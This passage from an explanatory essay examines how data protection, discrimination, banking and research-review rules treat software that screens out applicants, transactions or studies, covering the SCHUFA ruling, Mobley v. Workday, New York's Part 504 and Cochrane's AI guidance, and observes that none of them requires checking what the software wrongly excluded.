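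European data protection law already applies, and the EU's highest court has rejected an argument much like the one for exempting preparatory tasks. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

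The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency wouldn't have had to explain the score to the woman because it would have made no decision, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

Suppose software scores 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The other 950 applicants are rejected on their scores alone. Under the Court's reasoning, each of those rejections looks like an automated decision, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of one. The judgment was about credit, though, and an employer could argue that an application still waiting in a queue hasn't been rejected.

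Even where an automated decision is lawful, the applicant can usually ask for a person to review it. This protects people who know or suspect that software screened them out. Applicants who assume that a recruiter read their application are unlikely to ask for a review, so the right can't replace an audit. It also doesn't help reviewers find a relevant email or research paper, because nobody has a personal stake in whether someone reads it.

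The UK relaxed its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions more freely, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

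For ranked lists, the outcome may depend on whether "the decision" means the whole selection exercise or the result for one applicant. The recruiter in the example was clearly involved in the exercise, but no one was involved in rejecting the 950. Because the safeguards protect individuals, it makes more sense to assess human involvement separately for each applicant.

### Mobley v. Workday

US discrimination law evaluates exclusions by comparing how often a process rejects members of different groups. Derek Mobley sought more than 100 jobs and got none. He sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He cites one rejection, which arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, as a sign that no person had read his application.

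Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since, if the allegations are true, employers had handed over to its software part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

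If a discrimination claim over hiring software reaches trial, the rejected applications become central evidence, because nobody can compare groups' rejection rates without them. But the comparison detects differences between groups, not low recall, so software that wrongly rejected half of the suitable applicants in every group could pass it.

### Banks and systematic reviews

New York has an unusually specific rule on what monitoring software must cover. Since 2017, Part 504 of the state's financial services regulations has required the banks it covers to identify every source of relevant data and check that the data reach the monitoring system in full. They must test the system end to end, including its data, scenarios and output, both before and after introducing it. They must also keep reviewing whether the scenarios and thresholds still suit their risks. Each year, the board or a senior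 officer must certify compliance.

Part 504's duty to identify data sources addresses the kind of gap that left 92% of TD Bank's transaction volume unmonitored, although the rule doesn't cover TD Bank, N.A. because it has a national charter. Part 504 doesn't expressly require a bank to investigate a random sample of the transactions that raised no alert, so a bank could test every scenario carefully and still not know its recall.

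Professional guidance for systematic reviews leaves more to the review team's judgement. In 2025, Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, issued a joint position statement on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It supports the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including any work done by software. They may use AI if they can show that it won't undermine the review's rigour, and they should report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.

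A team that lets software exclude records should therefore be able to justify its cut-off, which many earlier reviews didn't report. But the statement sets no minimum recall and doesn't require teams to sample the excluded records, so two teams could follow it while accepting very different risks of missing a study.
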